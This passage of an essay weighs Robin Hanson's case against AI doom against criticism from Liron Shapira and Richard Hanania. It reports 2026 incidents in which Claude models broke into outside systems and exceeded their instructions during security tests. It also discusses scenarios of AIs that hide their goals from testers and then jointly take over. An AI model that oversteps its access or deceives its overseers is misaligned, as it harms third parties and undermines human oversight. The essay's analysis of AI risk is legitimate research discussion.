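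### Has the concrete problem appeared?

Hanson wrote in 2022 that no current system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". That is probably still true, but AI systems have since done things their makers neither wanted nor expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computers without permission during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to conceal anything.

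The UK's AI Security Institute ran a separate test, this time deliberately allowing internet access. A Claude model exceeded its instructions in nine of 43 runs, and this affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These incidents don't resemble foom, because the models had no secret plan and people could stop them and study what had happened. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which is the genie problem on a small scale. The incidents also harmed outsiders, whereas Hanson had expected firms that lost control of an AI to suffer most of the harm themselves.

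Companies did not always notice promptly, either. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Hanson's plan requires watchers to notice trouble while they can still act on it. A seven-month delay is tolerable for a small incident, but long if capabilities double every four months.

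In his March 2023 post, Hanson proposed working harder on control once people could see concrete, serious problems. It is reasonable to say that this condition has been met, although a stricter reader could require a system that its owners cannot switch off. The response so far has been much what Hanson recommended. Anthropic changed its practices within weeks, and METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

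It is less clear how much time remains. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and less on safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own report. If they are right, the safety margin shrinks as models become more capable, unless control also improves.

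Somebody who has saved up and is waiting for a warning sign may not be able to tell that it has come, even if a company has defined it in advance. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

### Artificial descendants

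All of this concerns keeping control for a while, and Hanson did not expect humans to keep it permanently, since on his "doom side" competition replaces them with artificial descendants. He told Hanania that factories would soon make our descendants from explicit designs, without DNA, and that natural selection would then act on those designs.

Hanson thought he could predict some of the results. Humans care less about the future than the present, which he attributed to a child carrying only half of each parent's genes. Evolution should therefore lead people to value resources for their children about half as much as resources for themselves. Over a thirty-year generation, that is a discount of about 2.3% a year. A creature that copies itself whole has no such reason to discount, so patient creatures should eventually own nearly everything. They should also want reproduction for its own sake,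 whereas humans mostly want sex and status and have children as a result.

The winners might at first be much like us. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a world run by ems, software copies of particular human minds, which soon dominate ordinary people. He said on the Jim Rutt Show that a typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human, in an economy that doubled roughly every month. Values could drift a long way in a short time. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he treated such drift as a problem with change in general, and said that people who feared it should try to slow all big changes rather than single out AI.

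This prediction makes his reliance on law harder to defend. Hanson told Hanania that perfectly patient investors would already dominate the economy if the law did not stop people from leaving their money to foundations that reinvest all of it. Legislators did not want the dead to rule the living. He expects selection to get around that obstacle eventually. To a fast-moving society of ems, human retirees living on old investments might look much like the dead. The law protecting retirees could prove more durable, since ems would need property rights too, but to cover ten years of a human's retirement it would have to last what an em would experience as ten thousand years.

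## How did listeners and critics respond, and did Hanson change his mind?

Hanania wrote in his introduction to the transcript that the conversation left him "much more optimistic about the possibility of my children reaching adulthood", even though Hanson had told him that artificial descendants would replace humanity. Hanania added that he would keep looking for believers in AI doom who might change his mind.

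Few other people seem to have responded to the episode in print. One commenter under the transcript had assumed that anyone with public opinions on the subject already knew the history of the debate. Another wanted to follow Yudkowsky around with a sign saying "Your optimism disgusts me!" Neither discussed Hanson's arguments. The serious criticism came from people responding to the same arguments when he made them in blog posts and in a later debate.

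### A bomb that breaks the trend

Liron Shapira, who later started the podcast Doom Debates, replied to Hanson's post of 3 March 2023 within about a day, more than a week before the episode came out. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he accepted that the history of growth shows a pattern but asked what justified using it to predict the next change.

Shapira imagined the United States accidentally dropping a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York, and asked whether everybody on Earth would die. To answer, you would work out what that much energy does and how the rest of the world would cope with losing a region 300 miles wide. The bomb would also transform the economy in minutes, whereas Hanson's transitions take a decade or more. He thought this break with the trend had no bearing on whether people would survive.

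He suspected that people decide whether a trend applies only after they have worked out the answer by other means. If they conclude from physics that the bomb will kill everyone, they call it a freak event that economic models were never meant to cover, but if they conclude that the world will recover, they use growth trends again to estimate how fast. People who use a trend this way can never use it to predict a catastrophe or rule one out.

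The bomb example does show that economic history can't tell us how fast everything can happen. But we can ignore the trend for the bomb because we have a tested theory of explosions, and nobody has a comparable theory of how fast an AI could improve itself. Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira called his estimates arbitrary but offered "no other basis for estimating such rates". The response was that fairly simple AI designs must exist that can plan a way to almost any outcome, and that there is no clear reason the path to the first one should be long. That doesn't supply a rate either, because a simple design could still take a long time to find, just as a short proof can take mathematicians centuries.

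The one good use Shapira allowed for past averages was in planning projects, where people usually expect to finish too early and it helps to look at how long similar projects took. He saw this as a remedy for a known bias, not as a general method of forecasting. Hanson could reply that forecasts about AI have a known bias too, since he counts several earlier waves of alarm about automation that came to nothing. Shapira did not accept those as evidence, because he expects a runaway process to begin only when AI gets close to human ability, much as a pile of uranium has no runaway reaction until it reaches the critical point. Decades of false alarms would come before the real one if he is right, but they would also happen if he is wrong.

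### Would the owners notice?

Hanson had argued that one AI could overtake the world only if it kept everyone else from using its key innovation. Shapira replied that a superintelligence could build its own highly productive economy from scratch, so what the human economy did would not matter. He also thought its powers would far outweigh any difficulty it had in coordinating its own parts.

One commenter objected that an AI has such powers only after it has pulled ahead of all the others, so they can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. This is a good objection to Shapira's post. But another reader answered that the owners' carelessness would be enough to explain it. Developers had no good way to measure which qualities make a model dangerous, and their training runs would not stop automatically when a model reached some level of them. Most developers did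 not believe in sudden jumps, so they had little reason to build an automatic stop. Even if a company did stop, its managers might decide to carry on, or an impatient employee might take the new design to a less careful firm.

They also disagreed about how well ordinary software is tested. Hanson's post assumed that owners would test AI about as well as they test other big computer systems. The critic said that most software outside fields such as aerospace and medicine is not well tested, and gave Microsoft's Bing as an example of an AI model released too soon. The reply was that businesses track their revenue closely and would investigate quickly if unhappy customers began to leave. According to the critic, firms often can't trace lost revenue to a particular fault, and customers often can't easily switch. An AI planning a takeover would also be unlikely to upset customers first. Another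 reader mentioned Heartbleed, a flaw that went unnoticed for about two years in an encryption library that much of the internet relied on.

The critic had the stronger argument. Revenue is a good way to detect faults that annoy customers, but a poor way to detect faults that hurt other people. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its model's January 2026 break-in, and sales figures probably could not have revealed it sooner.

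### Danger without foom

Readers of Hanson's own post raised two further problems. The first was that training might produce an AI that has its own goal and behaves well in tests so that its makers won't correct it. One reader argued that Hanson must think either that such systems are unlikely or that owners can easily detect them, and asked why he thought so. Hanson had said earlier in the discussion that he thought he understood such ideas, but that readers seemed to want him to take "a public test proving my comprehension" even on ideas that did not bear on his argument. This problem does bear on his argument, because he was counting on a decade of ordinary testing to catch misbehaviour.

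The second problem was a scenario in which AIs take over without any one of them pulling ahead. Companies hand more and more power to AIs that only pretend to share their aims. If people find out, the AIs no longer have a reason to pretend, and they all turn on humanity at once. If people never find out, they live off an economy that AIs run, and any AI that stops supporting its humans gains an advantage over its rivals.

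Hanson's "less than 1%" estimate doesn't cover this takeover, because the takeover doesn't involve foom. The estimate only partly covers hidden misalignment. An AI that fools its testers is one of his conditions for foom, but such an AI could also do plenty of harm if AI improves gradually.

One comment on *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* complained that Hanson gives his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk. The commenter pointed out that Paul Christiano and many others expect gradual progress and still worry about AIs seizing power. The complaint is a little unfair, since Hanson had answered Christiano in 2019, but refuting foom would not settle the question of AI risk.

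In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, from mid-2026, Shapira put the chance of doom at 50% and the chance of foom at only 10%. If he means roughly what Hanson means by foom, at least 40 of those 50 percentage points come from catastrophes without foom. Even if Hanson then persuaded him that foom is impossible, Shapira's estimate of doom would fall only to about 44%.

### The 2024 debate

Hanson and Shapira argued in person for about two hours in Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira* (July 2024). They remained as far apart as before, with Shapira putting the probability of AI doom at around 50% and Hanson putting it below 1%. Shapira later published much of the dialogue, with his second thoughts, in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*.

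Hanson and Shapira disagreed most deeply about why humans took over the planet. As in 2019, Hanson credited culture, meaning people's skill at copying what is useful from one another. He thought a brain a quarter the size might have done as well, given the right features. Shapira called culture "multiple brains passing notes" and said that each new idea still has to occur inside one brain. He doubted that an ape who was superb at copying physicists could invent relativity. If Hanson is right, progress comes from whole societies, and no single machine could get far ahead on its own.

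Shapira's example was AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, without books or lessons. He said somebody in 1970 might plausibly have argued that people play chess well because they have a culture of both. But a computer can play millions of games of chess against itself at almost no cost, and it can't practice on a coal plant that way.

Shapira made a stronger point about how innovations spread, which Hanson had said usually matters more for growth than inventing them. Shapira noted that one part of a giant AI could pass a discovery to another in under a millisecond, which removes the main delay in Hanson's account. Some of that delay would remain, because a farmer who hears of a new crop still has to find out how it grows in his soil, and an AI would also have to find out how a discovery works where it wants to use it.

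They also argued about the arithmetic behind Hanson's estimate. Shapira listed seven assumptions that foom requires and said that if each had an independent 50% chance, foom would have less than a 1% chance. The 50% figure was Shapira's illustration, though Hanson agreed that he was adding up many unlikely elements. Shapira called this a known trick, saying that anyone could make safety look just as unlikely by listing everything that has to go right. Hanson replied that Shapira would have to name some underlying event that would make all seven assumptions true together.

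Shapira more or less did so in his later analysis. He thought that once an AI has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals that people don't share, monitoring has probably failed somewhere along the way. If the leap in ability has a 50% chance, and each of the other six assumptions has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the combined probability is 27%. Hanson's low figure therefore depends on the other assumptions staying doubtful even after the leap.

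Hanson kept asking why bad advice from AIs would be worse than bad advice from consultants. Shapira imagined a future model giving a business owner a money-making script, and the owner running it without understanding what it would do. Hanson thought everyone else would have AIs protecting them, and that no single system could get far among billions at a similar level. A reader of the published analysis wondered why the billions would all work against each other, when tens of millions of people manage to form a country.

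Shapira challenged Hanson's reliance on law with the example of his own grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson said that sudden changes in law are worth watching for, and that a week's visit to Germany might have been fine even in 1935, though anyone retiring there would need to look further ahead. But Hanson compares humans in an AI economy to retirees, and Shapira pointed out afterwards that those humans would have no other country to escape to.

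Hanson's remedy was to mix humans and AIs. He thought one of the biggest risks was that people would treat AIs as a separate category, with their own legal, financial and political systems, so that the AIs would feel few ties to humans once they became stronger. He has also accused people who worry about AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an enemy because it is different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this charge in a January 2024 essay. It has some force against people who fear AIs merely for being strange, but less against Shapira, who worried about what a much stronger group might do and whose example was of humans doing it to other humans. Mixing is also not a reliable protection, since German Jews had shared courts, banks and workplaces with their neighbours for generations before 1933.

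### What Hanania kept

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania gave eight reasons why the pessimists might be wrong, each with a probability that he admitted making up. He argued that sceptics need only one of the eight to be true. He multiplied the chances that each was false and got a 12% chance that AI ends humanity. He then assumed a 40% chance that nobody could prevent this and a 40% chance that politics would get in the way, which left about a 4% chance of a danger that people could avert.

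He kept Hanson's argument about "betterness", crediting him by name, and gave a 35% chance that people are mistaken about what intelligence is. He also listed the idea that AIs would check one another, which is close to Hanson's argument from competition, but he gave it only 10% and did not mention Hanson. Without these two, his 12% would have been 21%. Hanson's arguments from the history of innovation and from law are not among the eight, though the essay ends by putting the burden of proof on whoever tells the elaborate story.

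On the podcast, Hanania had concluded that the danger was probably not worth worrying about. In the essay, he considered 4% high enough that people should work on the problem, and he was glad that some did. Hanson had mostly advised waiting.

One flaw in the calculation is that Hanson's argument about intelligence can be true without humanity being safe. He doesn't believe that intelligence is a single quantity an AI can increase, yet he still expects artificial descendants to replace us. Hanania conceded that some of his arguments overlap. Counting only the stronger argument in each pair he mentioned raises the figure from 12% to about 22%. Hanania thought a longer list would lower it again, but a reader objected that one could equally list many ways for AI to kill everyone and conclude that at least one is bound to happen.

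Hanania kept looking for people to change his mind. In June 2025 he debated Shapira, who took him through seven of the eight arguments in order, according to the chapter list Shapira published for *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*. The two arguments closest to Hanson's took up about nine minutes of the almost two-hour conversation. The remaining argument, that AI research would stagnate indefinitely, had no chapter of its own. Hanania had given it a 35% chance, which looks far too high after the progress of 2026, and dropping the argument would raise his 12% estimate to 19%.

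### What would change Hanson's mind?

In the 2024 debate, Shapira asked Hanson what event would make him worry about rapid human extinction. Hanson said he was mainly watching the automation of jobs. If machines began taking over tasks substantially faster, and the companies selling the automation earned correspondingly more, he would look closely at where the acceleration was happening. He still thought people could do little in the abstract and would mostly have to wait for concrete systems and test them.

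Shapira thought the warning would come too late. After the debate, he compared humans to a species of tiger that notices the Industrial Revolution in the growth figures but would need hundreds of thousands of years to adapt. During the debate, he had asked whether AI might escape the economy as humans had escaped the ecosystem that once kept them in check. Hanson replied that other species a million years ago had no councils to watch for threats and coordinate a response. That difference matters, but a coordinated response still takes time. If AI did 1% of all work and its share doubled every year, it would reach half in under six years, or in under two if the share doubled every four months. Job figures also leave out whatever AI is doing inside the companies that build it before they have a product to sell.

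Revenue from the most advanced AI seemed to be accelerating by 2026, so part of Hanson's signal may have appeared. But the signal also included many people losing their jobs, which can happen well after revenue starts to rise.

Hanson had not changed his mind as of mid-2024. He had told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, and he told Shapira that AI was still "just too far away from us" for useful work on its dangers. In 2023, a market on the forecasting site Manifold gave a 15% chance that he would publicly move his median date for human-level AI to before 2075 by July of that year. A year after that deadline, he still thought human-level AI might take a century, and said it was "not at all crazy" that people would be better than AIs at some jobs in 2100. No statement from 2025 or 2026 has turned up in which he revises that timeline or his estimate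 of less than 1%.
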